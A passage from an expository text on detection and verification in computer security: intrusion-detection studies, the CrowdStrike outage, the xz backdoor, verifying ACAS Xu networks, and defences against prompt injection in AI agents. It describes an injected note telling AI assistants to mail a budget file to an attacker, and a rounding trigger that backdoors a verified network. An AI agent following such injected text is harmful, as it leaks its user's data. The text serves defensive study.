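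The numbers of records and intrusions are Axelsson's assumptions, and his model treats each intrusion as a single event. Many intruders need a series of steps. If a detector has a 30 percent chance of noticing each step, and the detections are independent, the chance that it notices at least one of ten steps is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. In practice the detections are not independent, since an intruder who knows how to avoid one alarm can often avoid similar ones. But the calculation shows why it is sensible to look for several weak signs on the same computer before alerting anyone.

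### Tests on a simulated air base

DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to measure how well detectors worked. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues describe the first test, held in 1998, in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. They could not distribute recordings of real military traffic because it contained private and secret information, so they simulated an air force base. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. The researchers generated the text of some emails to match the frequencies of words and word pairs in about 10,000 real messages.

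Six research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of this traffic with the attacks labeled, then had to find the attacks in two more weeks of unlabeled traffic. The nine weeks of traffic included more than 300 attacks of 38 types.

At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 percent of the attacks of types they had seen in training, depending on the category. They detected less than 25 percent of the new attacks that disabled a service or gave an outsider access to a machine. One new attack disguised its communication as web browsing, and the top systems missed it completely. New attacks in the other two categories were about as easy to detect as old ones because they left similar traces.

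The best system detected about 75 percent of attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day. This looks much better than Axelsson's calculation would suggest because the test contained 120 attacks in ten days, or 12 a day. The system raised about nine real alarms for every two false ones. At a site with two attacks a day, most of the same system's alarms would be false, with 1.5 real alarms for every two false ones.

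The second test put more emphasis on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports on 18 systems from eight sites, tested against more than 200 attacks of 58 types. The best system in each category detected, on average, 72 percent of undisguised old attacks and 19 percent of new ones. For 10 of the 58 types, no system detected a single attack.

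Detectors often missed attacks for simple reasons. Some did not monitor the protocol that an attack used, and others had no matching signature. Some rules reacted only to rapid scans of a network, so an attacker could scan slowly and learn nearly as much. But one anomaly detector caught all 11 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights on one type of Unix machine. It used neural networks to learn the normal sequences of system calls on those machines.

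McHugh's main objection in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* was that the researchers had never shown that their artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that matter to a detector. They said it was similar but, apart from the word statistics, did not publish the measurements behind this claim. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the innocent traffic, so the test could not establish how many a real base would have. McHugh also thought the method favoured systems that people could tune to a known mixture of attacks and normal traffic, which nobody has in the field. He called the researchers' baseline, a simple keyword detector, a straw man because commercial products were more sophisticated.

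Later work showed that McHugh's concern about the data was justified. In 2003 Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found that, because of how the simulation worked, certain values of a routine counter in each network packet occurred in the 1999 data only in attacks. A detector could score well by learning those values but would be useless on a real network. McHugh still considered the evaluations the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison that he knew of. The drop from old attacks to new ones is probably the evaluations' most reliable result, because it compares the same detectors on the same traffic.

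### Why machine learning struggled

*Outside the Closed World* (Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, 2010) observed that hardly anyone ran machine-learning anomaly detectors on working networks, despite years of research and a task that seems well suited to machine learning. The paper explains why similar techniques succeeded in spam filters and product recommendations but not in network anomaly detection.

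Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. A spam filter has plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector typically learns only from normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. This works if the examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" in the title of the paper "Outside the Closed World". Real networks aren't closed in this way, because employees install new programs, a department moves its files overnight, or a news story sends thousands of visitors to one page.

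Mistakes also have worse consequences in intrusion detection. A shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but an analyst may need an hour to check a false alarm, and a missed attack can be disastrous. When a detector flags a computer's traffic as unusual, the analyst still has to find out what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow target, such as one kind of attack, and understanding why the detector works before relying on it.

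Endpoint security products have since made heavy use of machine learning, but often for a task closer to spam filtering. They train on large collections of files that people have labelled as malicious or harmless, which is consistent with Sommer and Paxson's argument. There is still pressure to detect unusual behaviour, though. Kutscher (2026) argues in *M-Trends 2026* that fixed signatures are no longer enough, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly and write custom programs that run only in memory.

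### Alarms that nobody acts on

Surveys suggest that many security teams work under the conditions Axelsson predicted. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm working for a security vendor, asked US organisations about their malware alerts. The average organisation received nearly 17,000 a week, of which staff considered 19 percent reliable and investigated 4 percent. These figures are the respondents' own estimates, and the vendor had an interest in a dramatic result.

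For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centres to study the causes of false alarms. They found that many of the alarms that analysts call false are technically correct. For example, a rule may correctly detect a tool for controlling computers remotely when the company's own administrator is using it. A better algorithm can't prevent such alarms unless it also has information about the administrator's job.

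In 2013 the US retailer Target failed to stop a data breach even though its malware detector had raised alarms. Attackers entered its network that November with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and installed software on its cash registers to collect card numbers. According to a 2014 report by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, the newly installed detector raised alarms on 30 November, as the attackers installed the program that would send the numbers out, and again on 2 December, when the first data left. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the warnings to headquarters in Minneapolis, which did not act on them. Target began to respond only after the Justice Department contacted it on 12 December, by which time the thieves had about 40 million card numbers.

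These alarms are easy to pick out in hindsight, but the staff saw them among many others that had turned out to be unimportant. The detector could have deleted the malicious programs automatically, but press reports said that Target's security team had switched this function off. Security teams often take this precaution with a new detector, because when automatic deletion is on, a false alarm could delete a program the company needs.

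### How long intruders stay

The most widely used figures on undetected intrusions come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for its clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The median *dwell time*, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery, was 14, up from 11 the year before. The security news site Fixed Intel gives 146 days for 2015.

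| Who first alerted the victim | All intrusions, 2025 | Ransomware only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own organisation | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The first row has improved from 43 percent in 2024. Even so, almost half of the victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else.

The last row shows why the median dwell time can fall even if nobody gets better at detection. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they encrypt a victim's files and demand money, so the median falls if they make up more of the attackers. In 2025, a change in the mix of attackers may have raised the median instead. Espionage groups were 16 percent of those Mandiant observed, up from 8 percent, and the median dwell time in espionage cases was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the higher overall median largely to these cases.

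Intruders stayed longest in places that detectors don't cover. Intrusions using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher explains that intruders put it on routers and similar network devices, which cannot run ordinary security software. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find an intrusion, they can no longer tell how the intruder got in or what was taken.

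Other attackers move too fast for an analyst. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals or encrypts the data. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent. A company with thousands of alerts a week would struggle to do this unless software responded automatically, for instance by disconnecting the computer. The detector then becomes a form of runtime enforcement, but its false alarms also trigger the response.

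### When the detector is the fault

Most large companies now install *endpoint detection and response* software on every laptop and server. It records which programs start, which files they change and which computers they contact, and it can stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Such products often run partly inside the operating system's kernel so that they can observe everything and resist tampering, but an error there can stop the whole machine. Running in the kernel also makes them part of the trusted computing base of every system they protect.

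On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection patterns to the Windows computers that ran its product, Falcon. The patterns were meant to catch attackers who misused a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike's own analysis describes roughly this sequence:

1. The definition for this type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
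2. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the code never looked for a 21st value and the mismatch did no harm.
3. One of the new patterns required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's checking tool had a bug and approved it.
4. Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, because Falcon started with them. CrowdStrike withdrew the patterns after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

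The error in CrowdStrike's Falcon was an out-of-bounds read, and no attacker was involved. Rust would have caught it, but a panic inside a kernel can also halt the machine. Falcon needed code that rejected the bad pattern and kept running. CrowdStrike later added a bounds check and a compile-time check that the number of values matches the number of fields.

After the outage, the vendor also began to release new detection patterns in stages. It had previously tested new versions of the program more cautiously than new patterns, which it treated as data and sent to everyone at once. Speed matters because a pattern gives no protection until it arrives. But the new patterns crashed machines almost immediately, so a short trial on a small group of customers would have exposed the fault while delaying protection only briefly.

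### What only detection catches

Despite this record, detection deals with some attacks that the other methods allow by design. A capability system limits an accountant to her own files, but it can't distinguish her from a thief who has her password. Mandiant reports that 11 percent of intrusions in 2025 began with a phone call in which the attacker tricked staff, for example by posing as a colleague who needed a new password. This was the second most common way in. Insiders don't need to break in. Some companies unknowingly hired North Korean IT workers who applied for remote jobs under false identities. Their employers gave them access, so only their behaviour could expose them, and the median time to discovery was 122 days.

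Detection can also help while a bug has no fix. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began to exploit a vulnerability seven days, on average, before its patch came out. Until the patch arrives, a company that runs the program can only contain the damage or notice the attack.

The discovery of the xz backdoor is a good example of detection without a specification. xz is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with hidden code that altered the remote login program on certain Linux systems. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on those machines.

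Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring its speed on a test system when he noticed that failed remote logins used a surprising amount of processor time. A login also took about 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March. The malicious version had reached mainly test releases of Linux, so few important systems were exposed.

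Most preventive methods would have done little against the xz backdoor. Someone authorized to publish new versions inserted it deliberately, and it was not a memory error. A proof that xz compresses data correctly might not have ruled it out unless the proof also covered the library's other possible effects on the program that loaded it. Sandboxing the compression code would have helped, but the library ran inside the login program with all of that program's privileges.

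Freund's discovery was partly luck. If the attacker had written faster code, the delay might have been too small to notice. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors have caused no delay, so this case shows that attention to small oddities can expose a backdoor, but not how often it does.

### Why breach statistics cannot settle the matter

Breach statistics can't show whether a company gets more protection from spending a given sum on prevention or on detection, because they include only discovered intrusions.

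Suppose two companies each face 100 attempted intrusions a year. The first invests in prevention, blocks 90, and discovers two of the ten that succeed. The second invests in detection, blocks 50, and discovers 40 of the other 50. The statistics show two breaches at the first company and 40 at the second, although they have nearly the same number of undiscovered intruders, eight and ten. Which company is better off depends mainly on what the 40 intruders did before they were discovered and what the undiscovered ones are still doing, neither of which the breach count measures.

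Comparing real companies is harder still. Successful prevention leaves few traces, since a bug that a compiler rejects never becomes an incident. Companies that expect attacks buy more security of both kinds, which can make security products appear to increase intrusions. Attackers also move on to easier victims, so better security at one company may lead to a breach at another. Mandiant's figures are also biased because they come from victims who found out about an intrusion and thought it serious enough to hire investigators.

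Controlled tests are more informative. DARPA had skilled attackers target the same helicopter before and after its redesign, and a company could similarly have one red team attack copies of its network with different defences. The test would cover only the attacks the team thought of, but the company could at least count the intrusions its defenders missed.

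## A neural network small enough to verify: aircraft collision avoidance

For some small neural networks, a solver can check every input in a chosen range, which a red team could not do. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft, called the *intruder*, and advises the drone whether to turn.

The system's designers first computed the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for the computers on existing aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes, and reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation.

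There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the drone's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder

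The output is five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Six layers of 50 units connect the inputs to the scores. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights set in training, then adds up the results and a constant. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. A network has about 13,000 weights and constants, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what it will advise by reading them.

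### One property, in words and in symbols

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores y must satisfy

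y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and 3.10 radians is nearly half a turn (π), so the aircraft are flying almost straight at each other.

### Splitting cases only when necessary

A solver tries to find an input that violates the property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

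Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the range breaks the property. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, so no known method is fast on every network.

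Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the patterns by putting off the choice between on and off.

1. It writes the network as linear equations in which each unit's sum and output are separate variables, without yet requiring that the output be the ReLU of the sum.
2. It looks for values that satisfy the equations and violate the property.
3. If some unit's output does not match its sum, it adjusts one of the two and repairs whatever the change has upset.
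4. If it has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, which often settles whether they are on or off. If no case has a solution, the property is proved.

Splitting on about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle all the rest.

### Bounding a whole range at once

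Most of the best solvers now begin by bounding the value of every unit. They start from the range of each input and work layer by layer until they reach the scores. One pass covers all the inputs in the range, and a graphics processor can work on many ranges at once.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, can give very loose bounds. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] but ignores that both come from the same x, so it bounds the difference between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. The network satisfies the property that its output stays below 0.4, but this bound does not prove it.

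Splitting the range of x in half tightens the bounds to [−0.5, 0.5] on each half. Keeping the bounds as formulas in x works better. The unit is always on between 0 and 1, so both terms equal x and their difference is exactly 0.

Now let x range from −1 to 1, so that the unit may be on or off. The solver can enclose it between two straight lines:

x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

The difference is then at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by the same argument, at least −1/2. To prove that it stays below 0.4, the solver splits at zero. When x is positive, both terms are x, and when x is negative, both are 0, so the difference is 0 in either case. The solver α,β-CROWN works roughly this way on full networks, and also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

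### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks on which they tested it, in just under eight hours total. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on four more.

It also found counterexamples. One property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when a slow intruder is far away, failed for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the specification was wrong. A counterexample to a different property revealed a real disagreement with the original table, which was to be corrected by retraining.

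Solvers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94 percent. The table shows its results on some of the sets.

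| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, for photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, for small photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

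The people who proposed the problems often removed easy ones, so these figures do not measure how reliable the networks are. They do show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformers, which belong to the same family as language models, are about 1,800 times smaller, but they multiply computed values by one another, which makes them harder to bound.

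A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this is weak evidence. The set contains few if any false properties, so a program that always answered "proved" would have done as well. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one answer counted as incorrect.

The solver is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and its correctness can't be assumed. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately. Writing a good solver has become much easier, though. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and gave no incorrect answers.

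### Real numbers and rounded ones

A proof about a network usually treats its values as exact real numbers, but the computer running the network rounds them. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. So (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of the additions, and that order can vary between computers or even between runs.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order or precision of its arithmetic, and change their answers accordingly. These networks could mislead every verifier the researchers tested.

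A malicious supplier could easily construct a version for ACAS Xu by computing t = 1 − ((2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³) and subtracting 10,000 × t from the score for "clear of conflict". In exact arithmetic t is 0, so the proof of the head-on property would succeed. On the drone's computer t is 1, so the network would advise "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead.

An honestly trained network has no such trigger, and its rounding errors are usually small. Engineers can allow for these errors by proving the property with a margin, for instance by proving that the score for "clear of conflict" is at least 0.01 above the lowest score. They then need to show that the error in the drone's arithmetic never exceeds what the margin allows. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising alternative because its rounding error can be bounded.

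The solver's arithmetic can also introduce errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and corrected its equations when the accumulated rounding error passed 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Keeping the aircraft apart

The head-on property also has little to do with preventing a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone less than 30 feet sideways. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, then whatever the network advises, they will pass within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

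Whether the aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advisories. Each turn changes their positions, which are the inputs for the next advisory. A proof about ACAS Xu therefore needs a model of the flight, just as the proof about the dosing network needed a model of the body. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the networks would prevent every collision.

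Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed why. Their model assumed favorable conditions for the system, in which the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

They worked backwards from the collisions, dividing all possible collision states into small cells and computing where the aircraft could have been one second before each. Then they ran the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision. If so, they went back another second. A trail that reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, or ten nautical miles, was a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

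Rounding can create paths that the real system would never follow, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original networks also caused a collision. The networks had performed well in simulation, and researchers had proved many of their properties, but neither had ruled out such collisions.

The result applies to an early prototype, so it does not show that the finished ACAS Xu is unsafe. Bak and Tran also proved that a version with rounded inputs is safe when the drone's speed is restricted. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS designs. Proofs about the whole flight are therefore possible for networks of this size, at least with idealised aircraft.

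This system may not need a network at all. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shrinks the table with a conventional data structure that represents it as chains of yes-or-no questions and stores repeated parts only once. Most learned policies do not have this option because there is no table of right answers to compress.

### Shields

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and check its actions. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers call this kind of check a *shield*. It follows the same principle as the Simplex architecture, but an algorithm works out in advance which actions to block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields from a simplified model of the environment and a specification written in a logic for events over time.

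Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells. Cell 0 is lava, and cells 1 and 2 are icy, so a robot that enters either one slides into the lava. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden cells, which contains only cell 0. It then adds every cell from which all actions lead into the set, first cell 1 and then cell 2. In cell 3 the robot can stay where it is, so the set stops growing. The shield only has to block the step from cell 3 to cell 2. "The robot is in cell 3 or higher" is then an invariant, whatever action the learned policy outputs.

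If the ice is only sometimes slippery, the algorithm can compute the probability of ending up in the lava and block actions that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small simulated grid worlds, including one where an adversary chases the robot. The algorithm computes the shield once, before training starts.

The policy can be a network of any size, as with Simplex. In the 2017 experiments, shielded programs did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better.

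The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the model of which actions are dangerous. In the 2026 grid worlds, a single command generates it from the simulator. For a real robot, engineers have to build and test the model, and it can be wrong in the same way as a braking model that assumes a dry road. A shield for ACAS Xu would remove the need to analyse the network, but engineers would still have to work out from which positions a turn can prevent a collision, which takes much the same flight model as Bak and Tran's proof.

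### No formula for a pedestrian

Five measured numbers are enough to define a dangerous encounter between two aircraft. A car's camera supplies hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the combinations that show a pedestrian, which is largely why we train networks to recognise them.

The number of inputs also rules out some methods. Bak and Tran's approach only has to run the network, so the network's size hardly matters, but too many input combinations make the approach impractical. Five inputs with 100 grid values each give 10 billion combinations. VGG16 takes 150,528 inputs, and at 256 levels each, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

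Researchers therefore usually prove *local robustness*. They take an image x that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

For the transformers in the competition, ε was 1/255 of the brightness range, a change that people would not notice. A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of images, but they all look like the original, so it doesn't cover an image of the same pedestrian after she has turned her head.

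Training can make even this limited guarantee easier to prove, but it usually makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for small photographs that labels 57 percent of them correctly. With ε at 8/255, a solver could prove that the correct label was stable for only 35 percent.

Some of the competition's problems involve more realistic changes. In one set, the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of these 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set uses a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a given distance, and the solver checks whether the distance estimated from each picture is close to the one requested. Using the generator reduces the inputs to five numbers, but the proof covers only pictures it can produce, and nobody has proved that these include everything a real camera might see.

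Text is harder still, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The sentence filters in the table are small networks meant to recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether she is talking to a robot. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers then generate variations of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the variations, and require the filter to give the same answer everywhere in the box.

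α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, and the property failed in 662 of them. A failure may not matter, because the offending point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. A success can also mislead, since a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The language model that produces the 30 numbers is not part of the proof.

The same problem would arise with a filter for harmful advice, and "harmful" is a vaguer category. Whether a paragraph about drug doses does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and the network receives neither as input. With faster solvers, people can check more properties of such a filter, but they still have to find a mathematical condition that matches what they mean by harm.

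## Language-model agents and prompt injection

A language model that works as an *agent* sends emails, edits files and moves money by calling *tools*, which are ordinary programs. Nobody has a formula for harmful text, but a gate can check these calls without judging any prose, because each consists of a tool's name and some arguments, such as an email's recipient. Several research groups have therefore put checks between the model and its tools, much as the Simplex architecture puts a switch between an untrusted controller and an aircraft.

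### The agent as a confused deputy

Suppose Ann tells her agent, "Send Bob the budget file. His address is in the notes from Monday's meeting." Everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and one of them has added a line telling AI assistants to send the file to a different address. If the agent obeys that line, it has followed a *prompt injection*, which is text in the data an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions.

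An ordinary agent works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far and requests a tool call, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that the software turns the whole conversation into a single string before each query to the model. That string contains both Ann's request and the attacker's line, and only the model's training leads it to follow the first and not the second.

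The agent is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it uses Ann's authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The software developer Simon Willison describes such attacks as a type of privilege escalation. Restricting the agent's capabilities helps less than it did at Tymshare, because Ann's task requires access to the budget and the right to send email, which are all the attacker needs.

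Willison called human approval of risky actions the best defence available at the time, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who have to approve many actions grow tired of checking them.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates the plan from the data. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe its parts. One model, the planner, sees only Ann's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For her task it might look like this:

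```python
notes = read_file("monday-notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The program's second line calls another model, the reader, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address. The planner finishes writing the program before the notes are read, so the attacker's text can't add a step, such as sending a second file.

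The attacker can still trick the reader into returning his address instead of Bob's, which also has the right form. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from that value inherits the labels.

| Value | Origin | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Anyone who attended the meeting | Everyone who attended |
| address | The notes, through the reader | Everyone who attended |
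| budget | Ann's own files | Ann and Bob |

Before each tool call, the tool's policy checks the labels. Suppose the email policy allows an attachment to go only to people who already have permission to read it. Bob's address passes. If an injection has made the reader return the attacker's address instead, the call fails and the budget is not sent.

The choice of policy determines which legitimate requests are blocked and which attacks succeed. This rule blocks Ann's request if Bob doesn't yet have access to the budget. Tallam and Miller describe a stricter default that rejects any call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, which would block the email even if Bob's address were correct. A looser rule that allowed email to anyone in Ann's company would let the attack succeed if the attacker works there.

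Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, along with injections hidden in the data. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the ordinary tasks without attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 84 of the 97 (86.6 percent) without CaMeL and 63 (64.9 percent) with it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped only from 75 to 71. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference between the models, but Sonnet 5's loss of 21 tasks is serious.

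CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. Odersky and colleagues, citing the CaMeL paper, report that none of 963 attacks succeeded when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Progent* that 39.9 percent of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-4o. The difference in models is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

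### Hiding text from the planner

A program written in advance can only branch in ways the planner foresaw, so it can't work through a to-do list whose items the planner didn't know. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the usual loop so that the agent can decide each step as it goes.

FIDES also labels data. When it combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dana may read the other, only Bob and Carl may read the result. FIDES also marks the result as untrusted if either document is untrusted.

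If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model summarise it, without seeing the contents. If the planning model opens the variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments.

Sometimes the planner needs to know only one thing about a text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The isolated model can then be limited to answering yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence. Eight options would give three bits, and free text sets no such limit. A policy can reasonably let the agent act on a single bit. An attacker could then put an unwanted meeting in Ann's calendar but couldn't turn the answer into a bank transfer.

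Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of label tracking can stop data from flowing directly to places the policy forbids. The proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. In Tallam and Miller's example, a program fetches a web page a secret number of times, and anyone with the site's access log can count the visits. The security kernels of the 1970s had the same problem with covert channels.

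In tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the FIDES policy on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real.

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of its tasks without a policy, while FIDES completed only 50 percent with one. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did about 8 points better than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy, and 16 points better with the stronger o1 model. That is the right comparison for choosing between two defended agents, but the drop from 84 to 50 percent matters more to a user deciding whether to turn the defence on. The drop would probably be smaller with newer models.

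Some of the lost tasks were ones FIDES is meant to refuse. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES can't use its labels to distinguish that from an injection.

### Permissions that shrink by themselves

Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, without changing the agent's design. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

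Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If this holds, the new policy only removes permissions, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change adds a permission, and somebody has to approve it. An injection that fools the policy-writing model therefore can't give the agent new permissions without that approval.

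This guarantee does not ensure that Ann's email goes to Bob. The model isn't given Bob's address, so the first policy might allow email to any address. After the agent reads the notes, the model proposes allowing only the address in them. The solver accepts this change because it only removes permissions, even if the address is the attacker's. If the first policy instead allows no email, the new address counts as an added permission, and Ann has to approve an address that the attacker may have changed. She can catch the substitution only if she knows Bob's address or checks it.

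Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though all added permissions were approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each added permission, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had little to do because only 6 percent of policy changes added permissions.

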